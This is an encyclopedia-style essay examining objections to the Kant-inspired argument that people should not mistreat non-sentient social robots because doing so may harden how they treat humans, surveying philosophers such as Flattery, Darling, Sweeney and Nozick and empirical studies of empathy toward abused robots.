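# Objections to Protecting Robots for the Sake of Human Moral Habits

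## The argument that robots should be protected for our sake

The habits argument, a position in the ethics of technology, holds that people should not mistreat certain robots, including robots that feel nothing, because doing so makes people more likely to mistreat one another. It mostly concerns social robots, which interact with people in a humanlike or pet-like way. Examples include PARO, a robotic baby seal that keeps dementia patients company; Pleo, a toy baby dinosaur; and Sophia, a humanoid from Hanson Robotics that received Saudi citizenship in 2017. Proponents worry about the person who strikes such a machine and the people that person deals with next, and do not claim that the machine itself suffers.

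In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, the philosopher Tobias Flattery lists nearly twenty authors and groups of authors who have defended the position at least in part. They offer a human-centred rationale, meaning that the reason for protecting robots lies in humans' habits, character or feelings and not in the robots. The reasoning comes from what Immanuel Kant told his students in the eighteenth century about a man and his dog.

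### Kant's dog

A being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right and can therefore be wronged. Damaging a bicycle can wrong its owner, but not the bicycle itself. On the most common view, which Flattery calls the properties view, a being has moral status because of its intrinsic properties. The property that usually matters in the debate about robots is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Some philosophers, including Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, think instead that moral status arises from relationships. Flattery sets their view aside because the habits argument makes most sense to someone who already accepts the properties view.

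Duties can be direct or indirect in the same way. A direct duty is owed to the being the act affects, while an indirect duty concerns one thing but is owed to someone else. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) gives everyday examples of indirect duties: it is wrong to set fire to a house, smear a painting or behead a teddy bear. The duty not to behead the teddy bear is owed to the child who loves it, not to the bear. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* quotes Kant's warning against confusing a duty "with regard to" other beings with a duty "to" them.

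Kant thought our duties regarding animals were indirect duties to people. On Flattery's reading, he accepted that animals feel but gave moral status only to beings that can govern themselves by reason. In the *Lectures on Ethics*, he imagines a dog that has served its master long and faithfully and has grown too old to work. If the master shoots it, he fails in no duty to the dog, but he damages his own humanity, which he has a duty to show towards other people. Kant reasons that the dog's service resembles human service, so a master who keeps the old dog until it dies practises the gratitude he owes to people, while one who shoots it stifles the feeling on which that gratitude depends. Kant writes that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men."

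That last sentence is a claim about psychology, and Kant supported it with illustrations. He cited William Hogarth's engravings of 1751, in which a child who pinches the tails of dogs and cats grows into a man who runs over a child with his cart, and finally into a murderer. He also said that butchers and doctors did not sit on English juries because the sight of death had hardened them. Neither example is strong evidence for the claim, because Hogarth could draw any sequence he liked and the jury rule reflects only what people believed about butchers.

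In the same lectures, Kant recognised duties concerning lifeless things, but he explained them differently from duties concerning animals. He held that people should not destroy things others could still use, because doing so is wasteful and inconsiderate, rather than because it hardens the heart. A robot that feels nothing is a lifeless thing, so on a literal reading of Kant it might belong in the same category as furniture. Anyone who applies his passage about the dog to robots therefore needs to explain in what respect a robot is more like a dog than like furniture.

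Writers on robots have mostly quoted Kant's *Lectures*, which trace duties about animals to duties to other people. Samuel Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, points out that the *Lectures* are students' notes, which Kant never authorised. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, which he published himself, Kant instead bases duties about animals on a person's duty to himself to preserve his capacity to share in the feelings of others. Camenzind thinks the usual complaint against Kant, that he relied on fragile claims about psychology, therefore applies only to the *Lectures*. This may be a little generous, since a duty to preserve a feeling forbids cruelty only if cruelty wears the feeling down. Still, the version in the *Lectures* depends more openly on a fact about how people change.

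### From animals to robots

In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (2005), the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson used a short story to make this argument. Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" is about Andrew, a robot programmed to obey humans and not to harm them. On the way to the library, Andrew meets some bullies who order it to undress and then to take itself apart, and it can neither refuse nor fight back. Anderson thinks that Andrew, as Asimov describes it, would have a good claim to moral standing, but she supposes for the sake of argument that real robots will have none. She then asks whether it would be acceptable to build machines that people may abuse at will. She answers that Kant would have abhorred the bullies' conduct because of what it could lead to, and in the story they do go on to insult the man who comes to Andrew's rescue.

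From this Anderson draws a strong rule. Human ethical laws must require respectful treatment even of things without moral standing "if there is any chance" that people would otherwise behave worse to each other. *Any* chance is a very low threshold, and few rules of conduct would survive if we applied it to every activity. She observes, more persuasively, that Kant tacitly relied on a likeness between the dog and a human being, so his argument gains force as robots come to look or function more like humans. She also notes that Kant allowed people to use animals for human ends, so by his reasoning they could use robots in the same way, as long as they did not mistreat them. In a note to the journal version, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), Anderson adds that she does not necessarily agree with Kant that robots like Andrew lack standing. She claims only that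 if they do lack it, there is still a reason to treat them with respect.

David Levy, who has written widely on relations between people and machines, reached a similar conclusion in 2009 for a different reason. He rejected the comparison with animals because animals suffer and robots do not, but he was concerned about the example people set. In *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* (2022), Paula Sweeney, a critic of the whole approach, quotes the central passage, in which Levy says that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it may come to think that human beings can be treated that way too. According to BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, some parents similarly worried that voice assistants were teaching their children to be rude, and Amazon and Google responded with optional features that encourage "please" and "thank you".

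Mistreating a robot could harden the person who does it, as in Kant's argument, or set a bad example for others, as in Levy's, and either effect can occur without the other. A man who smashes robots alone in his garage may harden himself, but he sets no example for anyone. A mother who swears at the robot vacuum cleaner may remain as gentle with people as she ever was, while her son may still learn from her example. The habits argument usually covers both effects, but evidence for one would not be evidence for the other.

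The best-known version is Kate Darling's *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012, published in a 2016 collection). Darling starts from the human tendency to project feelings onto robots that interact with us socially, as when people balk at hurting a robot they know is a machine. She then asks whether the law should give robotic companions limited protections modelled on animal abuse laws. She makes the Kantian argument that if we treat animals inhumanely we become inhumane persons, and says this "logically extends" to robotic companions. In support, she cites abuse-reporting laws in many US states, which recognise that cruelty to animals and cruelty to children often occur together. Evan Selinger, in *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*, takes her core insight to be that we should be wary of people getting used to mistreating humanlike machines.

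"Logically" overstates the case, because the extension holds only if a robot companion sets off the same responses in people as an animal does, and that has to be settled by observation. Darling also has a separate argument, which Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) quotes from her paper. If society protects animals because people are attached to them, whatever the animals' own capacities, then people's growing attachment to robots is a reason to protect robots too. This argument is also human-centred, but it differs from the habits argument because it would stand even if kicking a robot never changed anyone's conduct.

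### The argument step by step

Flattery has given the argument its clearest form. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. When we regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, our bad treatment of humans becomes more likely.
2. We ought to avoid whatever makes our bad treatment of humans more likely.
3. So we ought not to treat sentient-like robots badly.

A sentient-like robot is one that looks or behaves as if it could feel, whether or not it can. Examples include Sophia and the androids of *Star Trek*, but not a welding arm in a car factory. Flattery relies on such examples and leaves the exact boundary open. To treat a robot "badly" is to treat it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral status, so one can speak of mistreating a machine without implying that anyone has wronged it. "We" means most people, and "regularly" limits the claim to habits, so a single kick in a bad temper is not covered.

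The first premise is an empirical prediction of spillover, the carrying over of conduct or attitudes from dealings with one kind of thing to dealings with another. Flattery describes how this might happen. Designers often build social robots to engage the reactions people have to one another, so someone who hits such a robot and sees it cower will tend to flinch. The same flinch restrains him when a person cowers, and it weakens if he overrides it often enough. Any of these steps could fail, and reflecting on duty won't show whether they hold. The BBC Science Focus column says the Kantian idea is a good argument only if there is enough evidence behind it.

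The other premise is moral. Flattery assumes it as a prima facie duty, which is a duty that binds unless a stronger one conflicts with it. A blog post, *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), supports it by arguing that anyone who has a duty also has some duty to do what prepares them to carry it out. For example, a driver who must not endanger others should sleep before a long journey, although sleeping is not in itself a moral achievement. Put that way, the premise is hard to deny. It is also very general, since it does not mention robots and would apply to anything that coarsens people.

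### Three conclusions

Flattery's argument concludes with a claim about how people ought to behave. People discussing it easily move on to two further claims, that the law should forbid the abuse of robots and that robots have a right against it. Darling's paper has had two titles. Robohub and io9's *Should we extend legal rights to social robots?* both reported it as "Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots", while the version revised in 2016 has "Legal Protection". The difference matters because none of the three claims implies the next.

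The argument needs two more premises to show that a particular person ought not to abuse a robot. The first is that nothing more important outweighs the duty, since the duty is prima facie. An engineer who kicks a four-legged robot to test its balance, for example, has a decent reason for doing so. The second is that abusing robots would affect this person's moral habits. The empirical claim is about most people and their regular conduct, so someone whose habits really were immune would need another reason to stop.

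To support a legal ban, the argument also needs to show that the danger to humans is serious enough, and a ban effective enough, to justify restricting what people may do. People ought to avoid many things that no sensible legislature would prohibit. Property law already stops me from smashing my neighbour's robot, but a law founded on the habits argument would, as Flattery notes, also stop me from smashing my own, much as cruelty laws bind dog owners. Flattery thinks the argument gives a reason for such laws, in so far as we ought to prevent wrongs against humans, but he admits that deciding how much morality to legislate is a "difficult and tricky business".

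Whether a ban would give the robot a *right* depends on what the word means. Flattery uses it broadly, for any protection or assurance that a community gives a being, including a tenant's use of a parking space. In that sense, the argument needs to add only a definition, that whatever the law protects in this way has a right. In the strict sense, a right is a claim that a being holds against those who owe it the matching duty, so the argument needs the premise that people owe the robot something. Supporters of the habits argument can hardly add that premise, because they said from the start that the duty is owed to other humans.

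### Leaving machine consciousness aside

A more obvious argument for protecting robots is based on sentience. Sentient beings have moral status, and we have reason to make laws that protect beings with moral status, so if robots are sentient, we have reason to protect them. People can accept this argument and still disagree about whether any robot could be sentient. Flattery sees little prospect of agreement, because the answer depends on hard questions about the nature of mind. Anderson had met the same obstacle with Andrew. However aptly a robot talks about its feelings, a sceptic can reply that its makers programmed it to talk that way.

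The habits argument is attractive because it gives a reason for restraint without requiring robots to be sentient. Its supporters assume, as the sceptic does, that robots lack sentience. The premises concern how a robot looks and acts and how dealing with it affects people, which researchers can study without a theory of consciousness. If it turned out that some robot could feel pain, the premises would be no less true, although most supporters would then have a better reason for leaving it alone. (A strict Kantian would not, since Kant held that even a dog's pain gave it no moral status.) But the argument depends entirely on the effects on human beings. If people can be brutal to robots without treating each other any worse, it provides no reason to protect robots.

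Some critics find the argument unstable, because it is unclear why harming a thing that does not matter should corrupt anyone who knows that it does not matter. Others say that there is little evidence that cruelty to robots spills over into how people treat each other, or that the reasoning, applied consistently, would forbid far too much in some cases and permit too much in others. Still others object that the argument gives the wrong reason, and that cruelty to a robot may be a vice whatever its effects. Lawyers and philosophers also doubt that the argument can give a robot a right or justify much law, and Flattery himself suggests that people who fear the effects of lifelike robots might do better to build fewer of them.

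## If robots do not matter, why would harming them corrupt anyone?

Anyone who accepts the habits argument has to believe both that a robot does not matter in its own right and that hurting it makes people treat those who do matter worse. Critics think these beliefs are hard to hold together. If the robot does not matter, hitting it seems no different from hitting a cushion, and nobody expects that to corrupt anyone. Philosophers made this objection about animals before social robots existed, and two versions of it appeared in 1974.

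### Butchers and baseballs

In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagines someone who feels like snapping his fingers to some music and knows that, by a strange causal connection, the snap will kill 10,000 contented, unowned cows. Nozick expects readers to see something wrong with snapping, and he considers the Kantian explanation that such acts brutalise people and make them more likely to kill persons for pleasure. He then asks why there should be any such spillover. If it is all right to do anything at all to animals, a person who sees the clear line between animals and persons, and keeps it in mind as he acts, has no obvious reason to become more dangerous to persons. Nozick asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around, and whether someone who enjoys hitting a baseball squarely is much more likely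 to do the same to someone's head.

Kant had cited butchers as evidence for the opposite view, but neither he nor Nozick collected data on them. Nozick admits that whether spillover happens is an empirical question, but he is puzzled about why it should happen, at least among people "capable of drawing distinctions and differentially acting upon them". This restriction leaves out small children and anyone too angry or drunk to keep a distinction in mind. Nozick also notes that the spillover explanation would not apply to a person who knew he was the last on earth, since he would have nobody left to mistreat. Nozick thinks animals count for something in themselves, so he can drop the explanation and still object to the finger-snapping.

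Alexander Broadie and Elizabeth Pybus, in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, pressed a similar point against Kant's own system. Kant divided the world into persons and things, and held that people may use things as means to their ends. He counted animals as things because they lack reason. As Broadie and Pybus read him, Kant argued that using animals merely as means will lead people to use human beings merely as means. But nothing in his system separates animals from other things, because the only characteristic that could make a moral difference is reason, which he says animals lack. So if the argument works for animals, it works for everything, and people ought never to use anything as a means, not even a hammer. Broadie and Pybus call this absurd, and conclude that Kant excluded animals from morality and then tried to bring them back in indirectly.

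They also object that whether cruelty to animals hardens people depends on human psychology, whereas Kant meant to derive duties from reason, so that they would bind any rational being. On their view, an "indirect duty" to spare animals is therefore not a duty in Kant's sense. This is a serious problem for a strict Kantian, but less so for most writers on robots, who present their first premise as an empirical claim and need it to be no more than that.

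The point about hammers has a weakness, because Kant was worried about cruelty and did not object to using animals as such. A farmer who ploughs with an ox uses it as a means without hardening himself, but a farmer who beats it while it bellows may well become hardened. Broadie and Pybus ask Kant for a *morally* relevant difference between animals and other things, but a claim about what hardens people needs only a difference that affects people, such as a dog's yelping when it is hurt. Kant may have had this in mind when he called animal nature analogous to human nature. Broadie and Pybus take him to mean only that animals behave as if they had human psychological states, and they find the remark unhelpful. But extending his argument to robots depends entirely on that analogy.

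### The dilemma

The two critiques combine into a dilemma about any being that people supposedly ought to spare for the sake of humans, although neither Nozick nor Broadie and Pybus state it in quite this form. If the being resembles humans in a way that matters, for instance because it can suffer, the resemblance is already a reason to spare it, and the appeal to human habits is unnecessary. If it does not, harming it is like hitting a baseball, and nothing explains why doing so would lead people to mistreat humans.

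Most people can accept the first alternative for animals, because they think a dog's pain is reason enough not to kick it. Supporters of the habits argument cannot say the same about robots, because they grant from the start that robots feel nothing. They therefore have to explain why harming a robot would affect how someone treats others.

A few philosophers would choose the first alternative even for robots. In *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that behaviour is the best evidence we have of another being's sentience. If a robot behaved like a sentient animal, and nothing else in its behaviour suggested that it wasn't sentient, people should grant it moral status. Danaher does not say that today's robots meet this standard. On his view, people would have a direct duty to any robot that did, and they would not need the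 habits argument to justify protecting it.

The habits argument can escape the second alternative because a resemblance can matter in two ways. It can matter morally, by giving a being a claim on us, or psychologically, by triggering our responses. A wax apple has no food value, but it may still make a hungry person's mouth water. Similarly, if a robot's resemblance to a person matters only psychologically, harming the robot could change people even though it has no claim on them. The dilemma therefore does not refute the habits argument, but it leaves the argument dependent on the psychological claim that appearance alone triggers the responses that restrain people from hurting each other, even when they know there is no feeling behind it.

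### What people believe about robots

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, argue that analogies between robots and animals are misleading. They accept that people become attached to both, can train both, and can be helped or harmed by either. But as the University of Bergen's summary of their paper puts it, "Animals suffer and robots do not." They expect this to remain true of future robots, whose "suffering" would be a metaphor. They also doubt that violence towards animals leads to violence towards people. Philosophical Disquisitions reports their example of farmers and abattoir workers, whose jobs involve a sort of violence to animals but who do not treat humans the same way.

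Danaher complains that these critics assert the difference in suffering between animals and robots more than they argue for it. Supporters of the habits argument can accept the difference because, as Flattery replies, preventing animal suffering was never Kant's reason for kindness to animals. The argument needs only that people see a likeness between an animal's reactions and their own, and they can see the same likeness in a robot dog that cringes when someone kicks it.

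Sweeney's objection is stronger because it depends on what people believe about robots rather than on what robots are. People believe that an animal's pain behaviour comes from pain, and they explicitly believe that a robot's does not. A man who smashes robots therefore gets used to smashing things he believes cannot feel, and it is unclear why that habit should extend to beings he believes can. This argument relies on the same clear line as Nozick's. Sweeney also applies it to the worry about bad examples. Children who see a parent hit a crashed laptop do not conclude that people may be hit, and they would conclude this from seeing a robot hit only if they already classed robots with people in some respect. She limits her claim to the present and says the case would need reassessing if people came to believe that robots could feel pain.

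Sweeney still has to explain why people get upset when someone mistreats a robot. She argues that a social robot is a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it, a view she calls fictional dualism. The designer provides the basis for the character through how the robot moves, looks and sounds, and the people who interact with it imagine the rest. Someone who pities a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, when it gets stuck under the sofa is pitying a character whose wishes are being frustrated, since the machine itself has no wishes. Nobody can harm the machine in the relevant sense, because it only appears to have agency, or the character, because it is fictional.

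On this account, a social robot should be compared to a character in a film, and comparing it to a pet is misleading. A cinema audience may cry at the end of a film and laugh about it minutes later. Sweeney thinks that distress at seeing a robot damaged is also real, but does not linger as it would after seeing a living thing hurt. She also imagines a robot built for practising self-defence. She argues that fighting a person would feel entirely different, however well a student had learned to fight the robot. The student would face warmth, sweat and blood, and would have to overcome a reluctance to cause pain that they had not felt with the robot.

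Fictional dualism explains well how someone can feel sorry for a thing while knowing that it feels nothing, but it gives less reason to think that abusing robots is harmless. Flattery points out that its central claims are empirical, which Sweeney does not discuss. The comparison with films also leaves out Kant's worry about people acting against their pity. A film audience can only watch, so its pity has no conduct to restrain. Someone who beats a whimpering robot overrides any pity he feels, and on Kant's account this does the damage. Nor is it reassuring that the distress passes quickly, since the fear is that after enough beatings he will stop feeling it. Video games, which Sweeney also discusses, are a fairer comparison because the player does the killing, but whether they affect conduct is also an empirical question.

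### What people feel about robots

Flattery answers the objection about beliefs by arguing that moral reactions depend more on what people observe than on what they believe. A person can be certain that a robot feels nothing and still recoil when someone kicks it. Mark Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, likewise explains concern for robots partly by their appearance and by verbal and non-verbal "languages of suffering". If they are right, keeping Nozick's line in mind does not stop the reaction.

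The older evidence for this comes from a handful of experiments. In two studies published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues asked people to strike a robot or switch it off, and found more resistance when the robot simulated intelligence and emotion. In 2009, Laurel Riek and colleagues showed people videos of robots being treated harshly, and viewers felt more empathy for the humanlike robots than for the others. In 2015, Seo and colleagues found that people tended to feel more empathy for a physically present humanlike robot that simulated fear of losing its memory. The same year, Darling and colleagues found that people felt more empathy for small robot bugs called Hexbug Nanos when the researchers presented them as having mental lives.

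The Hexbug result fits Flattery's reply less well than the other results do. A story about a bug's personality does not change how the bug looks or moves, so if the story made people more sympathetic, they were not responding only to what they saw. They need not have believed the story, but a reaction that depends on one fits Sweeney's idea of a fictional character at least as well as it fits the idea that people respond to what they see. Flattery also fairly warns against inferring from such studies that participants thought the robots were alive, but the studies do not by themselves show that participants thought the robots were not alive either. Flattery says only that participants "almost certainly" did not believe the robots sentient.

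The best-known example is a workshop that Darling ran with Pleos, which are toy baby dinosaurs. Groups of participants played with their Pleos for about forty-five minutes. After a break, Darling told each group to punish its Pleo, which made them uncomfortable, and all of them resisted to some degree. When she told them to destroy the Pleos, everyone refused. The RSPCA's *Do we love robots more than animals?*, a first-person essay that begins with an experience with a Pleo, says that many people treat robots like living things "despite knowing perfectly well that they're machines". It adds that people's treatment of animals does not closely follow their beliefs about suffering either.

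People reacted similarly in 2015, when Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its robot dog, Spot, so hard that its legs scrambled to regain balance. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, although nobody thought that Spot could suffer. That same year, someone dismembered hitchBOT, a simple robot that had hitchhiked across several countries in an experiment on trust, and people mourned it on social media. Flattery admits that none of these cases is a controlled experiment but argues that there are too many to dismiss as anecdotes. The reactions have other possible explanations, though. A workshop guest might refuse to smash a Pleo dinosaur because it seems wasteful, or because they don't want others to see them do it.

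More recent studies asked people about both their beliefs and their feelings. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long, of people abusing a robot. The viewers then rated how humanlike the robot seemed and how angry and guilty they felt. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning a more humanlike robot or stronger feelings.

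| Robot | What people do to it | Humanlike | Anger | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-legged "spider" | Break off its legs one by one | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Two-legged robot | Kick and push it over | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Humanoid | Hit, shove and taunt it | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 |

Although the spider suffered the most obvious damage, it aroused the least anger. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from what appears to be the same group. One person who had watched a more humanlike robot wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings." Another, who had watched the spider, wrote, "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." These answers are better evidence for Flattery than the older experiments, because the same person reports both the belief and the contrary feeling. One viewer of the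 spider video, however, described their reaction as "Nothing, its a robot."

The cause of the difference in anger is less clear, because the researchers used existing internet videos that differed in more than the robot's shape. Several viewers thought the person pulling off the spider's legs was running a test, while the people in the other two videos laughed as they kicked and pushed. The laughter may have caused some of the anger.

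Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026), in *When a feature becomes a bug*, varied appearance more cleanly and found less of an effect. They asked 519 people to imagine that the manufacturer of their home robot wanted them to reset it because a defect might make it dangerous. The reset would erase the robot's memories, and the robot pleaded with them not to do it. Participants saw a face that was fully human, ambiguous or plainly robotic. The type of face made no significant difference to whether they would reset the robot, and it affected their expected discomfort only in combination with whether the face looked male or female. Since the robot pleaded in every version, the pleading may have left little for the face to add. A general tendency to attribute minds to things, measured with questions such as how much consciousness the ocean has, did predict the decision. Each extra point on that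 ten-point scale was associated with about a third of a point less willingness to reset the robot. The effect is small, but it is a problem for Flattery because it suggests that what people are ready to believe about minds influences how they treat a robot.

A device may not need a face or a body for people to think it has been mistreated. Keziah Naggita's (2026) *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* includes an experiment, first published with three colleagues in 2022, in which 332 parents watched an actress lose a guessing game against a small humanoid robot, a disc-shaped smart speaker or a tablet. In some versions she gave up, and in others she swore at the device, shook or slammed it, or did both. The parents imagined that their own child had behaved in the same way. When the actress was aggressive, 72% thought she had mistreated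 the device, compared with 12% when she was not. Across both kinds of behaviour, 52% thought so of the smart speaker, 42% of the robot and 33% of the tablet, but only the gap between the speaker and the tablet was statistically significant.

Text on a screen can have a similar effect. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 people label pictures with a chatbot that got the first twelve right and the last eight wrong, then apologised. People felt more empathy for the chatbot when it had a human identity and expressed emotion, and their empathy partly explained why they gave it more support. The study links how people feel about a machine to how they treat it, though it concerns kindness rather than abuse.

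Together, these studies give decent support to the claim that people can sympathize with a machine they believe has no feelings, but less to the idea that its looks are what matters. Pleading, a voice, a story or the laughter of bystanders may each affect people as much as looks do, and some people feel no sympathy at all.

### Having a reaction and losing it

The habits argument requires more than the reaction. For spillover to happen as Flattery describes it, people must also override the reaction until it weakens, and their restraint towards human beings must weaken with it. The studies above concern only the reaction. The videos lasted half a minute and the workshop an afternoon, and nobody had to mistreat a robot week after week. Flattery argues that the later steps are plausible, but the experiments he cites against the objection about beliefs show only that people have the reaction.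 They do not show whether people lose it, or towards whom.

Someone who kicks a robot dog every day may become indifferent to cringing in general, as Kant feared, or he may become indifferent only to the robot and still flinch at the distress of real dogs and people. In the second case he has learned to tell them apart by feeling as well as by belief, which makes Nozick's line more secure than before. Similarly, a surgeon who cuts patients calmly may still wince when a friend slices a thumb. Researchers could not distinguish the two outcomes by measuring only reactions to robots. They would need to measure reactions to people in pain before and after the weeks of kicking, and compare the robot-kickers with others who spent the same weeks breaking things that do not cringe.

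Brain measurements have not helped much so far. In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) showed 39 students pictures of human and robot faces, some with a needle piercing them. The students rated the human faces as being in more pain overall, but the needle raised the ratings about equally for both. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in empathy, did not differ between human and robot pain, but it also did not differ between faces with and without a needle. Because the measure did not register the needle even in human faces, it cannot show that people process human and robot pain in the same way, with a shared response that abuse of robots could wear down.

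The argument applies mainly to people who feel reluctant to harm robots but regularly do it anyway. The people in Darling's workshop were reluctant enough to refuse to destroy their robot dinosaurs, so they hardly overrode their reactions. People who feel nothing when a robot loses its legs have no reaction to wear away. This limit on the argument is an inference from how the mechanism works, and none of these studies estimates how many people feel reluctant and regularly act against it.

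Hromatko and colleagues found something like this combination. More empathetic participants expected to feel worse about resetting the pleading robot, but they were no less willing to do it. Yet it would be odd to say that they were corrupting themselves, because the robot might have been dangerous, which is a good reason to reset it. A nurse who vaccinates a screaming child also overrides a strong reluctance, and nobody thinks the nurse is becoming cruel. If overriding a reaction is harmful, the harm must depend on the person's reason for doing it, or lack of one. Supporters can accept this, since they object to abuse and not to every hard decision. But it makes the mechanism less like simple wear and tear and more dependent on how people understand what they are doing, as Sweeney and Nozick said.

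### Does the robot have to stand for a person?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow suggested one way that understanding might matter. In 2017 he considered the claim that men who rape female robots would become more likely to rape women. He argued that this could be true only if the rape of a female robot always or mostly *represents* the rape of a woman, because it can serve as an "advertisement" for the real crime only if it refers to that crime. Sparrow was partly defending a version of the habits argument, but Flattery draws a general principle from his remark that could be used against that argument. The principle is that doing something to robots makes a person more likely to do the same to sentient beings only if doing it to robots represents doing it to sentient beings. If that is right, people could smash robots without becoming more likely to harm sentient beings, as long as they took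 care not to think of the robots as representing anyone.

Flattery assumes that the representation must be in the mind of the person who acts, and he replies with a dilemma of his own. People do not always consciously think of a sentient being when they deal with a lifelike robot. In those cases, they either think of one unconsciously or do not think of one at all. If they think of one unconsciously, smashing a humanlike robot will automatically represent smashing a human, and the principle gives no protection. If they do not think of one at all, they still have moral reactions to robots, as the experiments show, so the principle is false.

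The second half of this reply fails for the same reason that the experiments discussed earlier were inconclusive. Sparrow's principle is about what changes a person's conduct towards others. Even if people react to robots that represent nobody to them, it does not follow that their conduct towards others would change. They might flinch at the robot and behave no differently afterwards. To refute the principle, Flattery would need a case in which abusing robots made people worse even though the robots represented nobody to them.

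The first half is stronger, and the written answers reported by Yang and colleagues give it some support. One person who had watched people kick the two-legged robot wrote, "I imagined a small child being bullied." Others, unprompted, compared the robots to pets or animals. But these were spectators, and the people doing the kicking may have had nothing similar in mind. An engineer who shoves a robot to test its balance is probably thinking about the test, while a man who gives a robot his former wife's name before he hits it is plainly thinking about more than the robot. Sparrow's principle suggests that the habits argument applies much better to the man than to the engineer, even though the two robots may look the same and take the same blows.

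An act can also represent something to the people who see it, not only to the person who acts. Burning an effigy of a politician represents an attack on that politician even if the man who lights it is thinking about something else. Similarly, a robot built to look like a woman could represent women to onlookers whatever its owner had in mind. Sparrow's word "advertisement" fits this public sense, since an advertisement works on those who see it. This reading goes beyond Flattery's interpretation, and it brings the principle closer to Levy's worry about the example set for others than to Kant's worry about the person who acts.

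### Stating the reason in public

Nozick's question raises another difficulty, which he did not pursue. Someone would have to justify a rule against abusing robots. Suppose schools and courts said that robots feel nothing and have no claim on anyone, but that people must treat them gently because people who abuse them may become cruel to each other. Each time they repeated this reason, they would remind people of the clear line between robots and persons. The rule is meant to preserve the feelings that hold people back when something cries out, but in justifying it, schools and courts would be telling people that a robot's cries express no feeling.

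How serious this problem is depends on how much beliefs affect reactions. If beliefs govern reactions, as Sweeney's objection suggests, announcing the reason for the rule would weaken people's feelings for robots, but the same beliefs would keep harm to robots from spilling over, so the rule would be unnecessary. If beliefs have little effect on reactions, as Flattery thinks, the rule would have a point, and announcing the reason would do it little damage because people would go on flinching anyway. So announcing the reason is not a decisive problem in either case. It is most troublesome if beliefs are strong enough to dull people's feelings for robots but too weak to keep the dullness from spreading. The evidence does not rule this out, since the Hexbugs and the imaginary home robot both suggest that stories and ideas about minds have *some* influence.

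A public rule against abusing robots could stop people from repeatedly overriding their reluctance, but it is less clear that it could cultivate the good feelings Kant had in mind when he praised the master who keeps his old dog. That master practises gratitude because he feels that the dog has earned something. An owner who spares a robot only to protect his own character is practising something closer to self-improvement, and it is doubtful that this would make him more grateful or compassionate.

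Supporters could avoid the difficulty by letting people believe that robots have feelings, but this would be deceptive. It would also give up the main advantage of the habits argument, which is that it does not require anyone to claim that robots are sentient. People who discovered the truth might then become suspicious of other appeals to their sympathy.

The parents in Naggita's study suggest a more honest reason. Those who were concerned most often cited a lack of patience, a lack of emotional control and rude or aggressive behaviour. A parent can tell a child, "You lost your temper, and you need to learn not to," without pretending that the device has been hurt, and stating this reason openly does not weaken it. But it applies to slamming a tablet as well as to shaking a robot, and the parents' level of concern did not differ significantly between any two of the devices. A reason that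 is easier to state openly has less to do with robots in particular, which is close to what Broadie and Pybus predicted when they said that Kant's argument would have to cover everything.

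## What studies show about effects on the treatment of humans

An experiment could show whether regularly mistreating lifelike robots leads people to treat humans worse. Researchers would randomly assign participants to mistreat a robot or interact normally with the same robot, then later observe how both groups treat people. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to mistreat robots may already differ from those who don't, for example by having worse tempers. It spreads such differences about evenly between the groups, so if one group later treats people worse, the likely cause is what its members did to the robot.

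A study of whether mistreating robots makes people treat humans worse would need a comparison group that does not pet the robot, because otherwise a gap between the groups might only mean that petting makes people kinder. The mistreatment would have to continue for weeks, since the habits argument concerns regular conduct. Researchers would also have to wait before measuring how participants treat people, because someone who has just been shouting at a robot may snap at the next person but be pleasant a few hours later. To test Levy's worry about bad examples, they would have to track people who watched the mistreatment, especially children.

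In 2023, Flattery knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly, and nobody appears to have run an experiment with a robot to test this since. Researchers could easily get people to mistreat a robot for such an experiment. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* describes a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which Bartneck and colleagues had a robot play the student who receives electric shocks for wrong answers. Every participant gave the maximum shock of 450 volts. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University Nijmegen, asked people to shake a robot violently, and that they felt guiltier when it made crying sounds or widened its eyes.

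These experiments were about how people treat robots and how they feel about it. A researcher could easily extend them by checking whether participants help a stranger on their way out of the laboratory. An experiment that had participants mistreat robots for weeks would be harder to justify, because an ethics board that took the habits argument seriously would have to consider whether it might make them worse people.

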